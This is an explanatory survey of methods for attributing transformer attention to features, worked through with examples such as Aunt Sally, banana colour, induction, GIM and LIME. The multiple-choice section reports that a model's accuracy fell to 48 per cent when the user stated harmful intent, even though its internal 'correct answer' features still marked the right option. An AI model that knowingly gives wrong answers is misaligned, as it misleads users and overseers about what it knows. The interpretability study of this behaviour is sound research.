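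Kamath and colleagues' method explains the attention score, but they acknowledge that it does not directly explain the attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. They can compute a table, including negative terms, for every key position, but they have to find the important negative terms by hand.

### Earlier uses

Several groups had used the decomposition before. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) applied it to dictionaries that reconstruct a head's query and key vectors directly, which avoids the step through the residual stream. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traces, in one example, how individual features form an important match between a query and a key. Kamath and colleagues also cite autoencoders trained with an extra penalty so that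 only a few pairs of features interact.

In related work, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trains autoencoders on the outputs of a layer's attention heads. The method can trace a feature in those outputs back to the heads and source positions that supplied it. Because it holds the attention weights fixed, it shows what information the heads carried but doesn't explain why they attended to those positions.

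An analyst can also build the table from the weights alone, as *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* does for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2. A dictionary of about 16,000 features gives more than 250 million pairs for each head. On a particular text, a pair contributes only if both of its features are active, so most of the work below starts from a prompt. Other methods need no dictionary. For example, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds a few interpretable components of a head's query-key space directly.

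### Choosing the heads to explain

A table covers one head at one pair of positions, and a large model has too many heads and pairs to inspect them all. Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, which shows how earlier features in the model contributed to later ones and finally to the answer. For each link between two positions, they calculate how much of the contribution each head carried. This amount is the product of the two features' strengths, the head's attention weight between the positions, and a measure of how well W_V and W_O turn the earlier feature into the later one. They then compute query-key attributions for the heads that carried the most.

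To make this calculation practical, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one attention layer. If a link could cross many layers, the number of possible routes through the heads would grow exponentially. With this approach, however, the links through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs close to the prompt studied.

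### Aunt Sally

In the prompt about visiting Aunt Sally, the attributions point to two kinds of features that raise the attention score in the heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". One kind represents names in general, and the other represents the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second preference by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction while the model runs. They weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input that the chosen heads use for their scores, so what the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". Because the change could affect the output only through the attention scores, this result also supports the explanation of attention.

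They had to steer between about 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads together. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer that had not been attending to it starts to. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. An explanation of a single head can therefore be correct even if changing that head alone barely affects the answer.

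Nothing in the word "Sally" identifies an aunt, so the model gets that information from the word before. In the heads that attend from the first "Sally" to the first "Aunt", most of the score comes from "first name" features at the query position paired with "title preceding name" features at the key position, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr". These heads then write features for "the last token was Aunt" at "Sally".

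This two-step pattern, finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating what followed it, is called induction. In the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah describes what the table for an induction head should look like. The feature for any word X at the query position should pair with the feature for "the previous word was X" at the key position. If the features are listed in matching order, the large terms lie roughly along the diagonal.

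A table with several large terms along its diagonal must come from more than one match. Kamath and colleagues found a small example when they changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt on the second "Mary". "Mary" features at the query position paired with "token after Mary" features at the key position, and "name of aunt/uncle" features separately paired with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak.

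If the score came from one direction in the query matched against one direction in the key, every row of the table would be a multiple of the same row. If two terms on the diagonal were large, at least one cross term would then have to be large too. Weak cross terms therefore mean that the head is making at least two comparisons. They also make the linear explanation more robust than in the example with F and M, because removing "Mary" from the query position should barely change the score gain from "name of aunt/uncle" at the key position.

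Kamath and colleagues say that even two comparisons are a large simplification, and they saw several other kinds of pair contribute. One was the query bias with general name features, which suggests that these heads favour names whatever the query position contains. Their attributions do not cover the effect of position. If a text mentioned several people with titles, the head would need to attend from "Sally" to the nearest title, and the features in the table do not explain how.

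A French prompt gave a similar result, this time with query features. The model completes a sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). Weakening "opposite" features at the query position made that answer much less likely, and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features at the key position had a similar but smaller effect on the output.

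### Multiple choice

In another prompt, the question is what year World War II ended, and options A, B and C are 1776, 1945 and 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. In the heads responsible, "correct answer" features at the key position raise the score by pairing with the query bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. These features also pair with features at the query position that signal a multiple-choice answer is due, which strengthens the tendency.

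Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and recorded how the model's answer changed. In some runs, they also added these features to option A or option C. They regard the results as confirming the mechanism. They could not explain how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because the inputs from other positions ran mostly through error terms.

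Goel, Gurnee and colleagues reported preliminary results on the same kind of head in the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the user intended harm. Even then, the "correct answer" features were stronger on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93 per cent of cases.

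The attributions show a second pair of features that counteracts the first. Harmful-content features at the key position combine with a refusal feature at the query position to lower the score. For comparison, Goel and colleagues computed the interactions of 1,000 random pairs of features in the same head. The harm–refusal interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for the random pairs. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features themselves, so those features still raised the score even where the heads stopped attending reliably to the correct answer.

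When Goel and colleagues weakened the refusal feature at the query position, the heads' attention shifted back towards the correct options overall, and most answers became correct again. Weakening the identified harm feature at the correct option did not reliably have the same effect. Removing either feature sets their shared term to zero, because the term is a product. But removing the refusal feature also deletes the rest of its row in the table, including its terms with any other harm features, whereas removing one harm feature leaves those terms in place. Goel and colleagues suggest that several harm-related features may be involved. They also found error components that interact with the refusal feature in ways they have not worked out.

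There is disagreement about how far "correct answer" features explain multiple choice in general. When a prompt lists the options before the question, a model that processes text from left to right cannot determine which option is correct as it processes them. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* compares prompts in both orders. Its experiments cover only the Llama 3 models and rely on a list of the heads with the largest direct effects on the output. Its author accepts that the analysis could miss a mechanism based on "correct answer" features if it works indirectly or through the same heads.

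### Is a banana yellow?

The clearest evidence that pairs of features control attention comes from a yes-or-no question. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set that does so when they clash. They call these concordance heads and discordance heads. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

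| Colour feature at the query position, with banana features at the key position | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raised | Lowered |
| Red | Lowered | Raised |

A directional explanation must specify the head as well as the two features, because the same pair can have opposite effects on the attention score in different heads.

To test this, they started from the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. Attention from the colour word to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, as expected from the signs in the table. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate steering strengths. Scaling up the output of a single concordance or discordance head also changed the answer.

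Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each respond to a different aspect of a statement, so the model answers "Yes" only if all of them detect a match, while one strong mismatch is enough for a "No".

The same heads also respond to arithmetic. The concordance heads attend more strongly from "23" to "5" in "18+5=23" than from "23" to "6" in the false version, "18+6=23". The discordance heads do the reverse. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of five pairs with the "5" feature, which raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads. Pairing with "6" has the opposite effects. Again, the attributions gave no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with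 the stated answer.

More generally, interactions between features skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, which do not depend on any dictionary, are skewed the same way. This is compatible with O'Desky's proof that every head has as many positive as negative directions in its squared term, because the positive and negative directions can still differ greatly in size.

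### Attributions for any pair of positions

Kamath and colleagues started from individual prompts, whereas HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, starts from an attention head and shows how it behaves across a large body of text. A user picks a head, browses passages where it attends strongly, and selects any query position and key position. The tool computes the attributions in real time, using a dictionary of ten million features.

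One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from the end of the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was performing induction on the sound of a word instead of the word itself, but it copied the same thing as in ordinary induction.

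In a second case, the attributions explained individual examples but did not predict an attention head's behaviour on new ones. Haiku's tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and a head in an early layer attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the particular three digits, which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the attributions had not indicated.

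They also re-examined a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions and found that its "correct answer" feature is one of many that mark some part of a text as relevant. These features are almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head's W_K matrix maps them to similar key vectors. Features with similar key vectors have similar score gains for any query, so features that look unrelated can have a similar effect on this head's attention.

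In the head from the Ivory Coast example, W_Q and W_K reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive average cosine, 0.17. After subtracting averages, the average cosine between the head's query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities was −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign cities.

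These figures suggest that the foreign city receives more attention because the country's features lower the scores of the other four. A table for the foreign city alone would not show this. Luger and colleagues note the same limitation in their own work, which has examined one query position and one key position at a time and so cannot detect behaviour that depends on competition between keys.

The public version of HeadVis includes the interface and a demonstration on all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, but users who want attributions in real time must build the server that computes them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models, lists the largest single and paired contributors to attention in Qwen3-1.7B. These lists apply to a trained substitute for the model's attention layers, not to the original heads. All three of these studies of Haiku came from Anthropic. In December,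 Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully and towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

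## How do the other positions change the answer?

Query-key attributions explain a position's score, but the same score can give very different attention weights, depending on the scores of the other positions. With a score of 2, key position A receives a weight of 0.665 when B scores 1 and C scores 0. If B scored 5 instead, A would receive 0.047. If there were 999 other positions, all scoring 0, A would receive only 0.007. A position with a low score can also receive most of the attention. If A scores −3, B scores −6 and C scores −7, A's weight is 0.936.

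### When only a rival changes

Suppose B's score rises from 1 to 2 while the query and A's key vector, and therefore A's score, stay the same. The logarithm of the summed exponentials, a term shared by all the log weights, rises by 0.351, so A's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.468.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) gives an exact rule for changes of any size:

change in weight = ℓ × (change in the position's score − change in the shared term).

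Here ℓ is the logarithmic mean of the old and new weights, which is the difference between them divided by the difference between their logarithms. For A, ℓ is 0.561, and multiplying by (0 − 0.351) gives the fall of 0.197. For B, ℓ is 0.345, and multiplying by (1 − 0.351) gives a rise of 0.224. The rule has the same form as the derivative wⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), but computing ℓ requires the new weights, so an analyst can use the rule to divide up a change they have already computed but not to predict one.

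In some heads the shared term hardly varies. The post *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* separates the effect of a token's position from the effect of its content and plots what remains of the softmax denominator for several texts, with "the" as the query token. In six of the twelve heads, which spread their attention over roughly the previous 50 tokens, the denominator depends mostly on the query's position in the text and much less on which tokens come before it. This is because averaging over many tokens reduces the variance. If the tokens were independent draws and a head spread its attention evenly over m of them, the variance of the denominator would be m times smaller than for a single token.

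For a head like this, the denominator is close enough to constant that a score nearly determines a weight. Three other heads attend mainly to the previous five tokens, and their denominators change sharply from one token to the next. Even among the six broad heads, one attends more to keywords and another to very common words, so their denominators vary with the style of the text. The marker that opens each text also takes a large share of the attention, which weakens the six heads for about the first 50 tokens.

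### Comparing two positions

Subtracting the logarithm of one weight from that of another cancels the shared term:

ln(w_A / w_B) = s_A − s_B = q · (k_A − k_B) / √d.

The difference between two scores is therefore a linear target that still describes attention. With the normalisation frozen, a feature at the query position changes this difference by g_A − g_B per unit, however large the step. In the earlier example where B's weight rose and then fell, each unit of the feature raised B's score by 1 relative to A's and lowered it by 1 relative to C's.

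Subtracting one score from another can also change which features seem to matter. The table shows how much each part of the query vector from the earlier worked example contributes to each of the three scores, and the differences between those contributions.

| Part of the query vector | A's score | B's score | C's score | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
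| G | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Feature F supplies half of A's score, more than any other part of the query. But it adds just as much to B's score, so it explains none of A's lead over B. Removing F would lower A's weight from 0.665 to 0.576 because C would gain attention, and A would still receive 2.718 times as much attention as B. Subtracting one position's score from another's also reveals influences that Kamath and colleagues have to look for by hand, such as a feature that raises one position's weight only by lowering another position's score.

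A score difference has limits as a target. It gives only the ratio of A's attention to B's, which is the same whether the two share nearly all the attention or a thousandth of it. The analyst also has to choose the rival, and the table shows that this choice affects the answer. Subtraction removes the softmax's curve, but the difference can still change at an uneven rate if a feature grows on both sides or the normalisation is recalculated.

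Comparing a position with all the others at once avoids the need to choose a rival. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for the signals that cause a head to attend to a position. In their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define relative attention as the position's score minus the average score of the other positions. For A in the example, this is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Relative attention is linear in the scores and is positive whenever a position receives more than an equal share of attention.

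A position can have positive relative attention and still receive little weight. If A scores 2, B scores 5 and C scores −3, A's relative attention is 1, but its weight is only 0.047. B and C count equally in the average of their scores, although C receives almost no attention. A feature that lowered C's score further would raise A's relative attention but barely change its weight.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, dropped this linear stand-in because it brought spurious components into their results. Their new method, ACC++, works on the attention weight itself. It splits the query position's vector into the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward blocks, then splits each output along the directions that the head reads. For each piece, it takes the amount the piece adds to the chosen position's score and subtracts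 the attention-weighted average of the amounts it adds to all the scores. It multiplies this difference by the chosen position's weight, and averages the product while scaling all the scores from zero to their actual values. It then removes pieces one by one, starting with the highest average, until the chosen position's weight falls below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 times an equal share of attention.

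ACC++ treats the key side similarly, but it removes a piece from all the key positions together, since a signal present at every position may give none of them an advantage. The resulting circuits (the sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour) were much smaller. For sentences in which Gemma-2 2B has to supply one of two names, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87 and from 7,086 connections to 215. The new method also divides the signals more finely, so replacing relative attention doesn't account for all of the reduction. Success was measured by a drop in the attention weight, so this is evidence about attention as well as the model's output.

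### Rules that depend on what else is in the text

A head's response to a pair of features can also depend on whether a third feature is present elsewhere, or on how often a word occurs. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to express such dependences as rules for GPT-2 small. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each attention head's output and looked for the input features that would activate each output feature. Their results therefore concern the head's output, which depends on both where it attends and what it copies.

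Two scores are computed from the weights and the feature directions. The attention score measures how strongly a query feature attracts attention to a key feature. The value score measures how much the key feature activates the output feature once the head attends to it. These scores combine to give three kinds of rule.

If a query feature and a key feature have both a high attention score and a high value score, they form a skip-gram rule, in which the output feature activates when the key feature appears anywhere earlier in the text and the query feature appears at the current position. For example, one feature in the first layer activates on "then" after an earlier "If". A single pair of features, with an attention score of 0.132 and a value score of 0.139, explains most of its behaviour.

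An absence rule arises when a competing key feature attracts more attention but doesn't activate the output feature. Another first-layer feature activates at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://", unless "twitter" appears in the text. The attention score with "com" is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://". The value score is −0.007 for "twitter" and 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" can have little direct effect on the output. It suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". A reader who saw only texts in which the feature is active could easily miss this exception and conclude that the feature detects web addresses in general.

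Counting rules depend on how many times a word occurs. One output feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues show example texts for this feature but do not trace its mechanism. They point to earlier constructions in which a head counts by splitting its attention between the repeated word and the text's opening token. Suppose the exponential of the opening token's score is four times that of each copy of "games", and ignore all other tokens. A single copy then receives a weight of 0.20. With two copies, the weight on each falls to 0.17, but their total rises to 0.33. With three, each receives 0.14 and the total is 0.43. An output feature with a threshold of 0.3 on the total weight would need at least two copies.

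### How well the rules predict

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which gives about 600 million possible pairs of key and query features. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores. For each of those, they took the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, leaving 10,000 pairs. They ranked these pairs in two ways, by the attention score multiplied by the value score, and by how sensitive the output feature's activation is to the pair's attention score, measured on a small set of texts.

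Friedman and colleagues then tested the skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen output features per head. For each feature, they used equal numbers of texts in which it was most active and texts in which it was inactive. A list of rules predicted activity if any of its pairs appeared in the right order with positive scores. Accuracy improved as the lists grew, and about 100 rules described a majority of the features well. Ranking by sensitivity caught more active cases with fewer rules but produced more false alarms. Features in higher layers needed more rules and still had lower accuracy, which they suggest may be due to the underlying features.

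This test gives little evidence about competition between positions. The prediction leaves out the softmax, so a web address containing "twitter" would count as a match. Such near misses are rare in a random sample of inactive texts, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision for this reason. A list of skip-gram rules could therefore score well even if it omitted every absence rule.

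To look for absence rules directly, they took the strongest pair for each output feature and checked for a distractor, meaning a key feature with a higher attention score for the same query feature and a negative value score. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common distractors are: over a quarter of features in the first layer according to the abstract, over a third of skip-gram features according to the introduction, and a majority of them according to the results. The share grows in higher layers. However, only 5 to 25 per cent of texts that contained a feature's skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, so a distractor in the dictionary does not necessarily interfere often.

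The output feature was less active on average in texts with the distractor. Because those texts could differ in other ways, Friedman and colleagues also took texts that matched a skip-gram rule and added one to four copies of the distractor at the front, testing only the first layer. The output feature's activation fell further with each added copy. This fits the idea that the distractor draws attention away, but they measured the activation, not the attention weights. A negative value score would also lower the activation, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

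The rules also assume that one feature at each position is enough. The pair "If" and "then" might raise the attention score while a pair of positional features lowers it when the words are far apart, and the head's attention would depend on the sum of the two effects. Friedman and colleagues also searched only among key features with high value scores. That search would miss cases where one feature at a position raises the attention score and a different one supplies the information.

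### When attention moves and the output does not

A distractor draws attention to a position that carries different information, so the head's output changes. If the new position carries the same information, the output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this second case attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). It happens within a single head, unlike the compensation between heads that Kamath and colleagues suspected in the Aunt Sally example.

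Their example has three key positions with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For simplicity, each value vector is a single number: 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Removing the first position's score moves all of its attention to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score moves its attention to the first position, which also leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves all the attention to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

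Each single removal takes a position's attention weight from 0.5 to 0 but leaves the output unchanged. An analyst who recorded only the output might conclude that the features behind that position's score do not matter. Suppose a text names the same person twice and a head copies the name from both mentions. Weakening a feature at one mention could move the head's attention to the other without changing the model's answer.

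Gradients of the output have the same blind spot. Let z be the model's output and let hₖ be the rate at which z changes as the weight on position k rises. A change in the score of j affects every weight, so the chain rule adds up the effects. Combining them with the softmax derivative gives

∂z/∂sⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(hⱼ − hₖ).

Each term compares j with one other position, k. The term is close to zero if k carries similar information, because hⱼ − hₖ is then small, or if k has almost no weight, because wₖ is then small. When every other position meets one of these conditions, the sum is close to zero. Edin and colleagues make this precise by assuming that hₖ is equal for all positions with a weight above some small ε. For any such position j, the gradient is then at most ε times wⱼ times the sum of |hⱼ − hₖ| over the remaining positions.

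Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a more realistic version of the example has weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is then 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005. The derivative of the first attention weight with respect to the same score is 0.495 × 0.505, or about 0.25, which is about fifty times as large. Saturation also makes the output's gradient small, but in that case the attention weight barely changes with the score, so we can distinguish the two cases only by measuring the weight.

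*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives an equivalent formula for the training loss. The gradient for a position's score is its attention weight times the difference between its contribution and the attention-weighted average contribution. When all the attended positions contribute equally, these gradients are zero, so training does not immediately favour any of them. The attention a head gives to each position may then depend on features that make no difference to the head's output on that text.

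To find self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues looked at the 1 per cent of attention weights that mattered most to the output. They kept cases in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of hₖ. Every input contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds that they chose to get a manageable set of examples. Removing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect on the output than the sum of the two separate effects, which is more direct evidence of self-repair.

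### The temperature-adjusted gradient

The remedy changes only how the gradient is calculated, so the model runs as usual. Before computing the softmax derivatives, the method divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and recalculates the weights, which makes them more even. In the example, 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. With these weights, the formula gives a gradient of 0.031 instead of 0.005, because the third position, which carries different information, now has more weight.

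The adjusted gradient is meant to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once. Edin and colleagues found it by trial and error, and in their tests it tracked the joint effect of removing two scores better than the ordinary gradient did. It is not the slope of the output in the model that ran. It also does not improve an estimate of how attention responds, because the ordinary softmax derivative already gives the exact slope of the attention weight.

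They combined the adjustment with two others in a method called GIM. One holds the normalisation divisor fixed, and the other halves the gradient at certain multiplications, such as that of queries and keys, where a change in the input would otherwise count twice. They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks a model's internal connections by importance, keeps only the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, and gives the rest values from a different prompt. The first score in the table measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer the circuits keep, averaged over different circuit sizes. The second measures how far the circuits' preference is from the full model's. Edge attribution patching, the main comparison, uses an ordinary gradient to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value.

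| Method | Preference retained (higher is better) | Distance from the full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same, averaging gradients along a path between two inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM leads clearly on the first score, but a value above 1 means the circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out connections that work against the answer. On the second score, GIM only ties with the best alternative. Edin and colleagues consider that score flawed because it penalises a method for correctly finding connections with negative effects. Both scores measure the model's output, so neither shows whether a method explains attention.

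It is also unclear how much of GIM's lead comes from correcting self-repair. In separate tests, Edin and colleagues ranked input words by importance and measured how much the output changed when they replaced the top-ranked words. Adding only the temperature adjustment to ordinary attribution patching improved the result in 11 of 30 combinations of model and dataset and worsened it in 15. Removing that adjustment from GIM changed the result by less than 0.1 in 28 of the 30. Edin and colleagues argue that GIM's three adjustments work best together, but a later test on single heads was less favourable to GIM.

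Whether to estimate a joint effect depends on the intervention being considered. If a feature appears at two positions and the intervention would weaken it at both, the joint effect is the relevant one. If the intervention would change only one position, the small ordinary gradient is correct, because the output would stay almost the same. Edin and colleagues say that their method naively assumes that any change affects all the interacting scores, and that this assumption may fail for some inputs and models.

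## What does changing the input and measuring the attention show?

An analyst can find out how attention responds to a change by making the change, running the model again and measuring the new attention weight. The new weight includes the effects of the softmax's nonlinearity, the competing positions and the normalisation, without approximation. But the result is exact only for that change, and it depends on what replaced the original token, feature or vector.

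Each procedure described here measures the attention weight from a chosen query position to a chosen key position in one head. Most published studies use the same procedures to measure the model's output instead.

### Leaving out a token

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, describes the simplest procedure, which is to run the model on the full text, remove or mask one token, run it again and record the difference. Testing every token in a text of n tokens takes n runs besides the original. The other tokens stay the same, but the model recomputes every layer, so the difference includes the token's effects through every route to the head and is evidence about that token rather than about a feature at the head's input.

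Deleting a token has two side effects on attention. It moves later tokens one place closer to earlier ones, which changes the rotary encoding between them. It also removes the deleted token's score from the softmax. In the example where A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, deleting B raises A's weight from 0.665 to 0.881 even if every other vector stays the same. Replacing the token with a mask token preserves the distances, but the mask token also receives some of the attention.

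The method assumes that the model processes altered text as it does ordinary text. To make this assumption more plausible, an analyst can substitute another word, as Luger and colleagues did when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other countries. Bau Lab describes ReAGent, which replaces each token with plausible alternatives, such as those from a model trained to fill in blanks.

### Removing or scaling one feature

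To test a feature, the analyst steers it at one position. If the analyst changes only the head's query or key input, as in Kamath and colleagues' experiments, the head's other inputs stay fixed and only its scores and softmax need recomputing. If the analyst changes the residual stream at an earlier layer, they must rerun the model from that layer for each feature and strength, and other features may change before they reach the head.

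Setting a feature's strength to zero removes the feature, and trying several strengths shows how the attention weight varies with strength. The method assumes that the direction represents the named property and that changing it alone is a meaningful test.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets one input feature at a time to zero in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Removing a feature related to the particles' relative momentum changed the difference in four heads' attention between two kinds of spray by 0.86 to 1.44 times its original size. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removes 20 directions in which a group of heads writes information about position. This changed the attention patterns of later heads most in layer 2, and the effect faded in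 deeper layers.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from a matched input. The analyst runs the model on both texts, copies the vector from the matched run into the original run, and recomputes everything that depends on it. Each patch requires one more run. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), attribution patching instead estimates the effects from a gradient, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Activation patching assumes that the positions in the two texts correspond and that the texts differ only in the property under study.

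Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a variant that restricts the change to chosen routes through the model. They studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence that names two people and then repeats one name, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads attend from the last token to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name. Wang and colleagues recorded the outputs of four earlier heads on sentences with three unrelated names and inserted them only into the queries of these three heads. Attention to the first "John" rose, and attention to "Mary" fell. On the original sentence, the four earlier heads therefore shift attention away from the repeated name.

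They then separated two signals that normally occur together, the identity of the repeated name and its position. They reversed one signal while keeping the other and found position had the larger effect. Together, the two signals accounted for the whole average difference in attention between the names.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, changes many words at once and fits a linear model to the results. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the version for text:

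1. Pick a random number of the text's distinct words, choose that many at random, and replace every occurrence of them with a placeholder for unknown words.
2. Run the model and record the response, which here would be the attention weight.
3. Repeat many times, giving more weight to versions that keep more of the original words.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the response from which words are present, with a penalty on large coefficients.

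The regression coefficients are the explanation. The model's parameters stay fixed, and each altered text requires one run of the model. Fitting a new regression for every text takes so much computation that *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights instead when explaining outputs, although attention weights don't capture interactions between tokens.

LIME assumes the words' effects are roughly additive. Suppose A scores 2, B scores 5, and C and any placeholder score 0.

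| Words present | Weight on A |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.047 |
| A only | 0.787 |
| B only | 0.007 |
| Neither | 0.333 |

The word at A adds 0.040 to A's weight when B's word is present, as in the original text, and 0.454 when it is absent. A linear fit that counts all four versions equally gives a coefficient of 0.247, about six times the effect in the original text. Fitting the log-odds of A's weight would avoid this error here, because A's word raises them by exactly 2 in both cases. With more words, the effects of the other words on the log-odds would still interact.

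### LIME and gradients in a one-layer model

Lopardo and colleagues compare LIME with gradients in a model simple enough to analyse. It has one layer of attention heads and a final linear layer, with no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. A special token supplies the query, which stays fixed. Their results are about explanations of the model's output, but a substitution turns them into results about attention.

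Take a single head. Let c be the weights of the final layer, let hⱼ = c · vⱼ be the output that position j would produce if it received all the attention, and let h̄ be the attention-weighted average of these values. The gradient of the output with respect to the embedding at j is

wⱼ W_Vᵀc + wⱼ(hⱼ − h̄) W_Kᵀq / √d.

The first term comes from changing what the head copies from j, and the second from changing how much attention j receives. In LIME, with many samples and a long text of distinct words, the coefficient for the word at j is approximately proportional to

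wⱼhⱼ − wⱼ′hⱼ′.

The primes mark the attention weight and output that position j would have if placeholders filled the text. Both explanations depend on wⱼ and on what the head copies, but only LIME depends on the placeholder. LIME's coefficient is near zero if the placeholder would receive the same attention and contribute the same output as the word, however much the word matters compared with other words. In tests on film reviews, the formula matched LIME's coefficients well, even for texts of a few dozen words.

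Fixing hⱼ at 1 and every other h at 0 gives an explanation of the attention weight on j instead of the output. The gradient becomes wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) W_Kᵀq / √d, the ordinary softmax sensitivity. The LIME coefficient becomes proportional to wⱼ − wⱼ′ for the word at j and approximately zero for all other words.

That last result depends on Lopardo and colleagues' assumptions that a long text sits inside a much longer window of padding and that scores stay within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, no position receives much attention, and changing one word barely affects the others. In a head that concentrates its attention, competing positions matter a great deal, as B does in the table, so the formula doesn't justify ignoring them there.

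### Removal and replacement can have opposite signs

The choice of replacement value, or baseline, can change the direction of a measured effect. Suppose a feature at B has a strength of 2 in the original text and 4 in a matched text, and each unit adds 0.5 to B's score. A and C keep their scores of 2 and 0.

| Strength of the feature at B | B's score | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0.107 |
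| 2 (original) | 1 | 0.245 |
| 4 (from the matched text) | 2 | 0.468 |

Removing the feature lowers B's weight by 0.138, while replacing it with the matched value raises the weight by 0.224. Dividing each change by the change in the feature's strength gives 0.069 and 0.112 per unit. Both are positive, so the feature attracts attention in both cases. An analyst who treats both changes as "taking the feature away" would wrongly conclude from the second that it repels attention.

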